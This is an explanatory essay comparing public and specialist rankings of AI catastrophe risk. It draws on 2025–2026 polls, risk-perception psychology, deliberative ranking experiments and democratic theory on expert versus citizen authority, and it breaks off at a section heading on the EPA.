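# Should public threat rankings constrain how AI risk is prioritized?

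## How far apart are public and specialist rankings of AI?

A threat ranking is the order in which people place several threats or issues. Polling firms, insurers and international bodies publish such rankings every year, and officials and donors consult them when deciding what to work on first. Many specialists (here, people who work on AI risk) put AI catastrophe at the top, meaning mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction caused by AI. In polls that give them a list, members of the public have mostly ranked AI below the economy, war, health care or climate change. Yet large majorities of the public want strict rules for AI. People who study or campaign on AI risk disagree about whether the low ranking should limit what specialists believe, what donors fund and what governments do.

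### Ranking, rating, salience and policy support

Pollsters measure at least four things that commentators tend to confuse: threat rankings, threat ratings, salience and policy support. A threat rating is how likely, severe or worrying people judge one threat to be on its own. Salience is how much weight people give an issue against others, for instance when they vote. Policy support is the share of people who favor a stated policy when asked.

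A voter scoring dangers from 0 to 10 might give AI an 8 and nine other things, including her rent, her father's care and a war, a 9, so AI comes tenth. When a pollster asks whether AI companies should have to pass independent safety tests, she says yes, because she can agree without making rent a lower priority. On election day she chooses a candidate based on rent. Her answers are consistent, but a journalist could use them to write that she is alarmed about AI, that she hardly cares about it, or that she demands regulation.

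Real surveys show the same pattern. In a spring 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, David Shor's polling firm, AI came 29th of 39 issues in importance. But according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, nearly four in five respondents in the same poll were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. Ratings and policy support are also high in other polls. Ipsos (2026) found that 66% of people across 30 countries believe an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of US adults backed independent safety standards even if these slow development.

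A ranking also omits how far apart the items are. The voter's tenth place is one point from the top, but someone else's tenth place could be a 2 out of 10. Rankings also depend on how the pollster divides the list. If "the economy" is split into four entries (jobs, prices, housing, gas), AI can fall three places without anyone changing their mind about AI.

### Where the public puts AI

AI fares worst in American election polls. On October 8–12, 2026, a few weeks before the congressional midterms, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war in Iran and 35% AI, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. Other pollsters found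 much the same top issues. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities. In the Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote.

The AP-NORC figures are separate answers that a reader sorts into a ranking. The five shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five issues, and nobody had to choose between them. When respondents must pick only one, issues below the top get much smaller shares. On election day, the AP Voter Poll asked for the single most important issue facing the country. About 4 in 10 voters said the economy and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which left roughly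 3 in 10 for every other issue combined.

Wording matters about as much as format. The Iran war drew 64% in the AP-NORC poll but 47% in a Gallup poll the same month, which counted only respondents who called the issue "extremely important". That 17-point gap, on a widely known issue, equals about half of AI's entire score in the AP-NORC poll. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because Gallup polled registered voters and AP-NORC polled all adults.

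*AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson, June 2026) describes a poll from outside the election season, in which the British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. AP-NORC found the same share, within the margin of error, in the United States, where the reporting had AI trailing far behind living costs. The polls differed in the other concerns listed and in the period respondents had in mind, which was five years for Public First's respondents but only the next Congress for midterm voters.

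The public's ranking also varies by country. Public First found Americans and Canadians the most negative about whether AI would make society better, and Nigerians the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Climate change leads the worldwide public list in the AXA survey described below, but in Blue Rose's American list, AI had already overtaken climate change, guns, child care, gas prices and abortion.

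Blue Rose also found that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, so its rank of 29th may soon be out of date. Gizmodo gives no sample size for the poll, so small differences in rank deserve little trust. A year earlier, in June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, surveyed five countries and found that AI ranked low among people's concerns.

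### The AXA surveys

The best evidence of change comes from the French insurer AXA. Every year, it has Ipsos survey experts and the general public on the same list of risks. Unlike election polls, the survey's two latest editions, AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025) and AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), allow a comparison between the two groups.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 3,595 in 57 countries | 4,345 in 62 countries and regions |
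| General public | 23,000 in 18 countries | 24,000 in 19 countries |
| Risks on the list | 25 | 20 |
| Place of "AI and big data", experts | 4th | 1st |
| Place of "AI and big data", public | 7th | 2nd |
| First place, experts | Climate change | AI and big data |
| First place, public | Climate change | Climate change |

The public ranked AI tenth in 2024, and over the next two years it rose to seventh and then second. The experts also ranked AI higher than before, and the gap between the two groups shrank from three places to one. The insurance experts' fourth-place ranking is therefore a year out of date as evidence that professionals outside the AI field are relaxed about AI.

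Some of this rise may come from changes to the questionnaire. In 2025 respondents chose five risks by their potential impact over the next five to ten years, and AXA gave five points for a first choice, four for a second and so on. That year's list included several risks similar to AI and big data, such as "disruptive technologies", "ethical risks regarding the use of technology" and "risks related to smart and autonomous systems". The 2026 list was five entries shorter despite adding at least one, social fragmentation, so AXA must have removed or merged at least six old entries. If some of those were technology risks, AI would have picked up their votes. This seems unlikely to explain a jump of five places, since Blue Rose and Ipsos found steep rises with quite different questions, but it could explain a place or two.

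AXA's "experts" think about risk for a living, but mostly do not study AI. In 2025, 82% of them worked at AXA, which counted all staff who answered, whatever their specialty. The rest came from its professional networks, mostly in financial services. The category they ranked, "AI and big data", is also not the same as AI catastrophe. People who picked it in 2025 gave threats to human rights and interests as their main concern. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) reports that 54% of the experts who ranked AI among their top risks called it rapidly emerging, and only 9% thought public authorities were well prepared for it. An insurer could hold both views without considering extinction.

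The gap between public and specialist rankings depends on the question, and it is narrowing. It is harder to tell how much of the narrowing has to do with catastrophe. In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction, and 4% chose AI. That figure is dated, since it comes from the first months after ChatGPT made the technology familiar. But the question was closer to the one specialists ask than anything in the newer polls, which mostly ask about "AI" and let respondents decide what that means. Respondents often have something other than catastrophe in mind. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), misinformation, job losses and data privacy led people's worries about AI, and fewer people were concerned about risks to human civilization. The Public First results differ somewhat, with loss of human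 control among the most common fears and many respondents describing AI taking over. The public probably ranks AI catastrophe lower than AI in general, and concern about catastrophe has probably been climbing too.

### Who puts AI first

The best-known specialist statement is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement puts AI in the top group of risks but doesn't rank the risks within that group, although people often cite it as the experts ranking AI first.

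Actual rankings come from people who compare catastrophes with each other. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives rough odds that each danger would permanently destroy humanity's prospects within a century: about 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. The careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, which steers many people into AI safety work, has for years listed AI first among the world's most pressing problems. This view now prevails among specialists, but there is a selection effect, because the people who work on AI risk are those who already think it is the biggest threat. The same effect exists among climate scientists and epidemiologists. It is no reason to think the specialists are wrong, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

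Ord's list also differs from the election polls because it ranks dangers by their chance of ending everything. A danger with a 10% chance of doing that and a 90% chance of doing nothing comes first by his method, but a voter deciding what Congress should do this winter may not rank it at all.

Other bodies of experts do not put AI first, even in 2026. For its 2026 *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 stakeholders in 155 countries. They ranked inaction on climate change as the most important of 28 risks, although concern about AI and other frontier technologies rose sharply. The more than 1,300 experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* chose geoeconomic confrontation, which includes fights over trade and tariffs, as the top risk both for the present and over two years. State-based armed conflict came second on the list of immediate risks,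 which it had led a year before. A disagreement between the public and experts about AI is therefore partly a disagreement among experts, and the public differs most sharply from one group, the people who study AI catastrophe.

### Three constraints and four parties

If the public does rank AI catastrophe well below where specialists rank it, the claim that this should restrain specialists can mean three different things.

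They may be making a claim about the world, that a low public ranking is a reason to believe the risk is smaller. This is the evidential constraint. Perhaps ordinary people notice something that specialists have talked themselves out of noticing. The argument works only if the public has considered the danger and judged it small, so the relevant polls are those about likelihood or impact, such as Rethink Priorities' question or AXA's. The 35% in the AP-NORC poll has almost no bearing on it, because a voter can believe that AI may well kill everyone and still not count it among the issues that decide their vote.

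The legitimacy constraint is the moral claim that it is wrong to set collective priorities against the public's ranking. Its defenders can grant that the public misjudges the size of the risk and still object to expert override, which means setting policy by expert risk estimates where these conflict with public opinion. For them, the relevant figures are those on what people want their government to do first. In an AP-NORC poll about the next Congress, about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted lowering the cost of living to be among the highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 wanted the same for ending the war with Iran (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

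The practical constraint is a prediction that policy far from public priorities will fail or be reversed. A senator could accept every specialist estimate, have no objection to experts overriding the public, and still expect a costly AI law to fail as soon as voters blame it for higher prices. This prediction depends on salience and policy support. It is unclear whether broad agreement with AI rules in a poll amounts to a mandate, meaning public authorization that is specific and firm enough for officials to rely on when making policy.

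Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and the claims affect the four parties that a public ranking might constrain differently. Researchers estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and only the evidential constraint can affect their estimates, because what voters want from Congress does not change the odds of losing control of an AI system. Donors also consider the size of the risk, but a low ranking can attract them because it may be a sign that the problem is neglected, meaning that it receives few resources relative to its size. People disagree about whether the legitimacy constraint applies to private donations at all.

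Advocates face the practical constraint first because they need an audience. If that audience cares more about jobs or children, they can use reframing, presenting AI catastrophe through concerns that people already rank highly. Governments have the least freedom to depart from public rankings. They tax people and forbid things in everyone's name, so the legitimacy constraint applies fully to them. They also need a sound estimate of the danger and a law that will outlast the next election.

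## Do public rankings express values that expert estimates omit?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that most people do not rank dangers by expected deaths, meaning the chance of each disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. They may simply be getting the numbers wrong, but they may also care about things that an expected death toll leaves out, such as whether anyone agreed to run the risk. If so, officials can learn something from a public ranking that no specialist could supply, and the legitimacy constraint is much harder to dismiss.

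### Dread and unfamiliarity

The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that economic data show how much risk a society will accept for a given benefit. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people directly. The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and some of their husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food coloring, handguns and nuclear power.

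Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the procedure in 2013 and describe it in detail in *What makes risk acceptable?* One group ranked the 30 items by risk of death, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky got a 20. Another group did the same for benefits to society. Everyone then judged whether each item was already safe enough and, if not, how many times safer it needed to be.

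The last measures were nine seven-point scales. They covered how voluntarily people take on the risk, how soon death follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how far skill or care can avert it, and how new it is. They also covered whether the risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or react with dread, and how likely it is to be fatal if something goes wrong.

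The answers were strongly correlated. When people thought a risk was voluntary, they usually also thought it was well known and controllable. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds a few dimensions underlying many correlated scores, reduced the nine scales to two. The first, dread, covered hazards that are catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut level. The second, unfamiliarity (the researchers called it "unknown risk"), covered hazards that are new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood. In later studies, lack of control and an unfair split of risks and benefits were also associated with dread.

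Slovic reviewed a decade of this research in *Perception of risk* (1987). In his group's studies, League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while a panel of risk experts ranked it 20th. Dread, lethality and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years predicted the lay judgments almost perfectly. None of the nine scales was related to the experts' judgments, which followed annual death counts. Yet League members estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an ordinary year than any other item. They were worried about a disastrous year, for which they gave very high estimates that many engineers considered absurd.

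The pattern has lasted. Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited Americans online, kept the answers of 75, and found nearly the same order of risks as in 1978 (a rank correlation of 0.83). Respondents rated handguns, nuclear power and smoking riskiest. The same two dimensions explained the ratings, though dread now counted for more.

In the original 1978 study, the riskier people judged an item to be, the more they wanted its risk reduced. In 2013 this link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Respondents in 2013 rated handguns the riskiest item, but on average considered the current level of that risk about acceptable. They rated motor vehicles as less risky, yet wanted them to be roughly five to eight times safer. This is weak evidence, since there were only 75 respondents and some of their answers are hard to believe, such as that skiing should be 7 to 12 times safer. Still, it gives some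 reason not to treat a high threat rating as a demand for action.

### Two hazards with equal expected deaths

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000 people in the town beside it, and 10 people die each year on a local road. The plant's expected deaths are also 10 a year (0.001 × 10,000). If only expected deaths count, an official has no reason to rank one risk above the other.

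Over 50 years, the road kills 500 people, while the plant most likely kills nobody. The chance of 50 years without an accident is 0.999 to the 50th power, or about 95%. In the other 5% of cases, at least 10,000 people in the town die.

Drivers choose the road, mostly know its reputation and can slow down. The townspeople never agreed to the plant, and nothing they do at home makes an accident less likely. If its products and profits go to a city 200 miles away, they also bear the danger for other people's benefit. A town that loses 10 people a year still has a school, a hospital and most of its families, but after 10,000 deaths in one night there may be nobody left to run the school or the hospital.

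Correcting the death count would address part of the last point. If losing the hospital causes further deaths, an analyst should add them to the plant's toll, which means the two tolls were never equal. But no correction to the count would capture consent or fairness.

Acting on them leads to more deaths, however. Suppose the official can afford either a safety system that halves the chance of an accident, which saves five expected lives a year, or crash barriers that save seven drivers a year. If she protects the town, she accepts two more deaths a year on average. Many people would make that trade. Others would choose the barriers, perhaps because the drivers' deaths are certain and will happen this year, and neither group would be making a factual mistake.

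A resident may want a plant closed because he wrongly thinks the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 10. He may also care about consent. An official who knows only his demand cannot tell how much of it comes from his concern about consent and how much from his wrong estimate.

### Values or blunders

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks public rankings differ from expert estimates mostly because people misjudge how large risks are. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that people judge risks with mental shortcuts that often mislead them. One is the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It leads people to overestimate the risk of tornadoes and homicides, which make the news, and to underestimate the risk of diabetes. Sunstein calls errors in both directions misfearing. "Democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to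 their blunders," he wrote, and he proposed giving more authority to experts who are insulated from politics and who weigh the costs and benefits of each rule.

Sunstein wanted to take values into account. Cost-benefit analysts try to measure them by how much people will pay to avoid a risk, or how much they must be paid to accept it. If workers demand an extra $100 a year for a job with an added 1-in-100,000 chance of death, analysts infer that preventing one death is worth $10 million. They then combine that figure with the best scientific estimate of the danger. In the plant example, this method would replace the resident's 1-in-10 estimate with the scientific one but keep something like the value he places on safety.

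In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected that facts and values are hard to separate. Slovic had also helped start the psychometric research. They proposed that people form beliefs about risk that fit their picture of a good society, a tendency they called cultural cognition. People differ in how much they prefer individual to collective solutions, and hierarchy to equality. Someone who likes both markets and hierarchy tends to hear a warning about industrial pollution as an attack on competent people, and concludes that the pollution is fairly safe. An egalitarian who already distrusts industry tends to conclude that it is dangerous. On this account, experts who overrule such beliefs also overrule a view about how people should live together.

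Cultural cognition explains why opinions on unrelated risks come in bundles, which mental shortcuts alone do not explain. Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, cite a survey in which 79% of liberal Democrats but only 15% of conservative Republicans accepted that human activity is warming the planet. They also describe a later experiment by Kahan and other colleagues, in which participants read a small table of invented results and had to judge whether a skin cream helped or harmed. Fewer than half got it right, and people who were good with numbers did better. For other participants, the researchers relabeled the table as evidence on gun control and crime. Liberals did well when the table showed that gun control had reduced crime, and conservatives did well when it showed that crime had risen. Skill with numbers helped mainly when the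 answer suited the reader's side, so thinking harder will not by itself remove this bias.

Sunstein answered in *Misfearing: A Reply* (2006) that cultural cognition is itself a form of limited rationality. People pick up beliefs from those around them, and their moral commitments influence how they see the facts. This explains why members of a group make the same mistakes, but a man who thinks a toxic chemical is harmless because his friends do is still wrong. Officials should respect his values while telling him the truth about the chemical's toxicity.

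In their rejoinder, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) insisted that worldviews shape expert judgments too and that a democracy may not simply dismiss popular ones as failures of reasoning. But they conceded that if they had seemed to say that democracy requires respect for every culturally rooted belief about risk, however mistaken, then "we overstated our position". The two sides then agreed that some beliefs deserve no deference, but still disagreed about how many and about whether experts can be trusted to decide which ones.

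Christiansen and Hallsson, then at the University of Copenhagen, criticize both sides. They accept Sunstein's principle but doubt that anyone can apply it as he wants. A call for regulation always combines beliefs about the facts with judgments about what matters, so it can't be treated as purely a value or purely a mistake. They propose that a government follow the policy people would want if they had the facts right. An official who knows that the resident has the odds wrong must therefore still find out what he would want if he had them right. He might still want the plant closed, or he might settle for a better alarm. Cost-benefit analysis is a poor way to find out, because it applies prices from the job market to quite different situations. The same mental shortcuts also distort what people say they would pay, and analysts usually discard the answers of those who refuse to put a price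 on safety.

This leaves governments with what has been called the responsiveness dilemma. A government that follows the fears people express will give too much weight to false beliefs, but one that ignores those fears will give too little weight to people's values.

They reject the cultural argument for following expressed fears, using an example. Suppose people oppose limits on a chemical because they trust industry, then come to accept that it makes people living nearby gravely ill. If they change their minds, their earlier opposition rested on a mistake, and the government had little reason to follow it. If they still oppose any limit, they seem not to care about the sick, and the government has little reason to follow that preference either. The case is less clear when people have the size of a risk only somewhat wrong, since they might reasonably keep their view about how much health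 should count against business. These critics think cultural cognition does support public deliberation, in which people can revise beliefs and values together.

Their argument depends on scientists agreeing. They note that when the evidence allows a range of probabilities, experts have no special authority to pick one number, and public perceptions may help guide the choice. Theories of democratic authority differ on how large a role this gives the public.

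### What informed people rank

A group at Carnegie Mellon University had been testing one form of deliberation since the 1990s. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) thought that earlier ranking exercises had used inconsistent categories and that nobody had checked whether the results could be reproduced. In their method, risk experts define the risks, choose the attributes that matter, such as deaths per year or the quality of scientific understanding, and write a standard summary sheet for each risk. Groups of citizens then rank the risks. As a test case, the researchers invented a middle school with 22 health and safety risks.

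In a typical session, participants read the sheets and rank the risks privately. Next they rank the attributes by importance, and the organizers calculate the risk ranking those weights imply. Each participant compares the calculated ranking with her first one and thinks about why they differ. The group then debates a joint ranking, and each participant makes a final private ranking, which may differ from the group's.

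The researchers tested the school case on laypeople and risk experts. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) describes a test of the method on 218 risk managers, who ended up with similar rankings even where they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Later trials covered other kinds of risk. In *Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004), 23 laypeople ranked ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a trial in a Chinese city with five groups of eight or nine people. Twenty-six members of the public in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica each spent five to six hours in 2012 ranking ten threats to the United States, including hurricanes, pandemic flu, cyberattacks and a terrorist nuclear bomb.

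The table gives the average correlation between any two participants' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Participants | Risks | Agreement at the start | Agreement at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US risk managers | Fictional school | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| US laypeople | Fictional county | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Chinese participants | Environmental hazards | 0.29 | 0.70 |
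| US laypeople, three groups | National threats | 0.15 to 0.44 | 0.54 to 0.77 |

Informed laypeople can thus agree about as well as professionals, though they start further apart. Social pressure may explain some of the convergence. In the 2012 workshops, the group's joint ranking predicted people's final private rankings about twice as strongly as their own first rankings did. But participants reported that they had known little beforehand and had learned at every stage, and the relation between their rankings and each hazard's actual consequences stayed as strong or became stronger. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares rankings of homeland security risks made by this method with those from a nationally representative survey, and concludes that the deliberative rankings were better informed and less biased.

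After hours of study, the 2012 participants still endorsed some of the psychometric qualities. They placed the largest number of deaths in a single event among the three most important attributes, along with average deaths per year and severe injuries. Their concern about the scale of one disaster persisted after they had received a good deal of information, so officials cannot dismiss it as ignorance. Delayed effects, poor scientific understanding and uncertainty, which belong mostly to the unfamiliarity dimension, came last. The workshops provide less evidence about consent and fairness. The sheets covered whether people could control their exposure, but none of the 17 attributes recorded who had agreed to a hazard or who profited from it.

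Participants disagreed most about the nuclear bomb. One group ranked it first of the ten threats, another third and another sixth. They mostly disagreed about how likely it was, which the sheets could not settle. Some pointed out that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others thought that weapons always spread in the end. The risk managers had also agreed less about risks with high variance. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) therefore argued in *2000 Progress Report* that officials need not only the final ranking but also a full description of where people agreed, where they disagreed and which risks caused difficulty.

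### The low ranking of AI

An AI catastrophe would score near the extreme on almost all of the 1978 scales. It is new, scientists understand it poorly, and it could kill enormous numbers of people at once. Nobody outside a few companies and governments has much control over it, and most of the people at risk never agreed to it. Going by the psychometric research, people are likely to find it very risky.

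Many people see AI as a threat when pollsters ask about the danger by itself. Two-thirds of respondents in Ipsos's 30-country poll believed that an AI-based defense system could become a threat to humanity, and loss of human control was among the most common fears in Public First's 15 countries. Dread predicts these threat ratings reasonably well. It wasn't meant to predict priorities, since the League members were judging the risk of death, not what Congress should do first.

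Experts and the public have also switched positions since the dispute over nuclear power, when laypeople feared a rare disaster and experts pointed to the annual death count. On AI, specialists fear the disaster, while most voters are thinking about this year's bills. People usually defend public fears by citing consent, fairness and the scale of a single disaster. All three are reasons to rank AI catastrophe higher, so anyone who defends its low ranking as an expression of values needs to cite a different value.

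The most obvious value that expert estimates might omit is priority for present needs. A voter may think that a government should help people who cannot pay for medicine this month before it guards against something that may never happen. She resembles the official who chose the crash barriers. Her view is reasonable, and it fits polls like AP-NORC's, in which people named the issues that would matter to their vote.

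In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked which threat was most likely to cause human extinction, and only 4% chose AI. A difference in values does not explain this result, because the question was about likelihood and not what the government should do. Someone who puts medicine first would have no reason to answer it differently. Most respondents must have thought other threats were more likely, or had hardly thought about AI at all. Sunstein's availability heuristic would explain this well, since no AI catastrophe has happened and so no example comes to mind. People can dread a danger when they consider it and still rarely think of it.

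The speed of the change since then also suggests inattention. In AXA's surveys, the public moved AI from tenth place to second in two years. Such a fast change is more likely to come from people starting to pay attention than from people revising their views about present and future needs, which they seldom do so quickly. The comparison is imperfect because AXA changed its list of risks and AI became far more capable, which gave people new reasons to worry.

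Cultural cognition seems to explain little of AI's low ranking so far. If people ranked AI according to their picture of a good society, Americans should be as divided over it as they are over climate change. But in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. This could change, since global warming was not especially divisive in the early 1990s either, as Christiansen and Hallsson note.

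A more mundane explanation is that many people ranking "AI" may be thinking of a familiar chatbot, which they chose to use and which has never frightened them, rather than a catastrophe. If so, a low rank expresses neither a value nor a belief about extinction.

Present needs, then, probably explain much of AI's low place in election polls, while inattention or disbelief probably explains more of its low place when the question is about likelihood. To find out how much of the ranking deserves deference, we would need to know what people would want if they had the facts right, but the most important fact is in dispute. A Carnegie Mellon summary sheet for AI catastrophe would need a line for expected deaths per year. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a 1-in-10 chance over a century, roughly Toby Ord's figure, works out to eight million expected deaths a year. A skeptic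 who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 would write 800, far fewer than die on American roads each year. The groups that could not agree about a terrorist bomb would find it harder to agree about AI catastrophe.

A pollster could still separate the two explanations by asking half of her respondents to suppose that the chance of AI catastrophe this century is 1 in 10, and the other half that it is 1 in 100,000. Both halves would then rank AI catastrophe against health care, living costs and war. If it stays near the bottom even at 1 in 10, people are putting present needs first, and a democratic government has to take that into account. If it ranks much higher at 1 in 10 than at 1 in 100,000, the low ranking mostly reflects people's beliefs about the odds.

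## Who should set priorities when citizens and specialists disagree?

Even if that experiment showed that the public ranks AI catastrophe low mainly because people think it is unlikely, officials would still have to decide whether to act on the public's estimate of the odds or the specialists', and someone must have the authority to make that decision. Democratic theorists have developed several answers to who that should be, mostly with economic policy, science funding and climate change in mind.

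### Citizens choose the aims

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, proposes that citizens choose a society's aims, and that legislators, officials and experts find the means. *Values Only Voting* (2017), a Bleeding Heart Libertarians post critical of the idea, explains that citizens could not judge the means without becoming experts in sociology, economics and political science. Aims are different, because modern societies have no moral experts whom everyone accepts. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), Christiano grants that some people may think better than others about what a society should pursue. But citizens disagree about who those people are, so a state that gave them extra power would be openly favoring some people's interests over others'.

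Citizens must set aims definite enough to guide policy, and "keep people safe" is too vague. They must also decide how much of one aim to give up for another when the two conflict. Christiano thinks citizens are in charge as long as everyone else in the system pursues those aims faithfully.

A threat ranking mixes aims with facts. A disease that kills 10,000 people every year has a higher expected toll than a danger with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive, which works out to 8,000 deaths a year. An official who counts only living people would therefore put the disease first. If she also counts everyone who would never be born, extinction comes first, probably by a wide margin. Scientists can try to improve the one-in-a-million figure, but on Christiano's view citizens decide whether unborn people count and how much. When people tell a pollster that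 health care matters more than AI, they don't reveal how likely they think each danger is or how much they think unborn people count. An official who wants to follow Christiano therefore can't just adopt their ranking, and has to ask them about their aims.

Christiano later accepted a criticism from the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija. Under his original choice-of-aims model, citizens could choose the aims and never learn whether anyone was pursuing them. Christiano (2019) calls the model incomplete for this reason in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*. He now thinks citizens need reasonable confidence that their aims are being pursued, and he hopes that rival parties, interest groups and scientists will raise the alarm when a politician relies on bad science. He also worries that politicians pay more attention to affluent and educated people because those people know more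 about politics.

These alarms are hard to apply to AI catastrophe. They go off when a claim falls below a scientific community's standards, but a minister could put the odds of catastrophe at 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000 and find respectable people to defend either figure.

### Being right and being in charge

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out an old argument for expert rule: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers or that only an elite knows them. David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, thinks neither reply is conclusive. He rejects the inference that those who know should rule, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), replying to the suggestion that economists should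 get more votes.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, compares politics with medicine. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, however much the doctor knows. Most people never consented to their government, so its power needs some other justification, and Estlund requires one that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. He counts many mistaken people as reasonable, but not the crazy or the vicious. A reasonable person might doubt that educated voters choose better, for example, because those voters may share a bias that nobody has thought to measure.

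Reasonable people can doubt the judgment of AI specialists, many of whom entered the field because they were already worried. On Estlund's view, this doubt defeats the specialists' claim to rule even if they are right about the odds, so specialists whose only authority is their expertise may not override citizens.

That doesn't make the public's ranking authoritative, though. Estlund notes that a coin flip would treat everyone equally, yet nobody would accept a government that made laws that way. He concludes that democratic decisions bind people partly because the procedure tends to reach good answers. His model is a jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because the jurors have heard evidence and cross-examination and argued with one another. Poll respondents have done none of this. A legislature's decision to put AI catastrophe ahead of fuel prices after holding hearings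 on AI would therefore have an authority that a poll lacks.

*Authority and Expertise* argues against expert rule without relying on Estlund's acceptability test. It holds that experts may have authority over people only to make up for those people's unreliability, and only if obeying the experts doesn't bring back much the same problem. With AI it might, because citizens who can't judge the odds of catastrophe will also struggle to judge whether to obey the experts who put AI first or those who told the World Economic Forum that geoeconomic confrontation was the top risk.

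### What informed citizens would choose

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher thinks priorities should reflect what people would want if they understood the issue. In *Plato's Revenge*, an essay on climate change published in Logos, he cites a survey in which only 16% of Americans were very worried about global warming, but denies that this made the government right to do little. He argues that votes matter because people use them to express their interests, and most people deeply want their descendants to be able to live decent lives. When voters endanger that future because they have the facts wrong, he says, their votes no longer express their interests.

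Kitcher proposed a standard for deciding what scientists should study, which Keren (2013) describes and criticizes in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*. Under this standard, the right research agenda is the one citizens would choose after experts taught them what each line of research might achieve and they discussed it with one another. The citizens would start with different preferences, revise them after seeing what others need, and try to reach a consensus that represents everyone fairly. Kitcher doesn't want an actual majority vote because he fears a tyranny of the ignorant.

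Applied to threats, this standard would replace the public's ranking with the one that informed citizens would reach after deliberating. Keren objects that we are not very good at predicting what these imaginary deliberators would choose. A specialist can always say that an informed public would agree with him, and nobody can prove him wrong. In his climate essay, Kitcher suggests sending small groups of citizens "behind the scenes" with the experts and having them report back to everyone else. People could actually try this, and the citizens might return unconvinced by the experts.

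There is a little evidence on how people's values change when they think about extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone agrees on the order, so the researchers asked whether the gap between the first and second outcomes was larger than the gap between the second and third. If extinction is uniquely bad, the second gap should be larger, because losing the last fifth of humanity also means losing all future generations. About 23% of participants gave that answer. The share rose to about half when the researchers reminded people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they added that the survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a far better world.

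Many people therefore give more weight to the future once they consider it. But the largest increase depended on the promise of a far better world, and no expert can confirm that such a world will come. An organizer who briefs citizens on AI catastrophe would have to decide whether to describe such a future, and that choice could change the ranking.

### How the EPA ranked its problems

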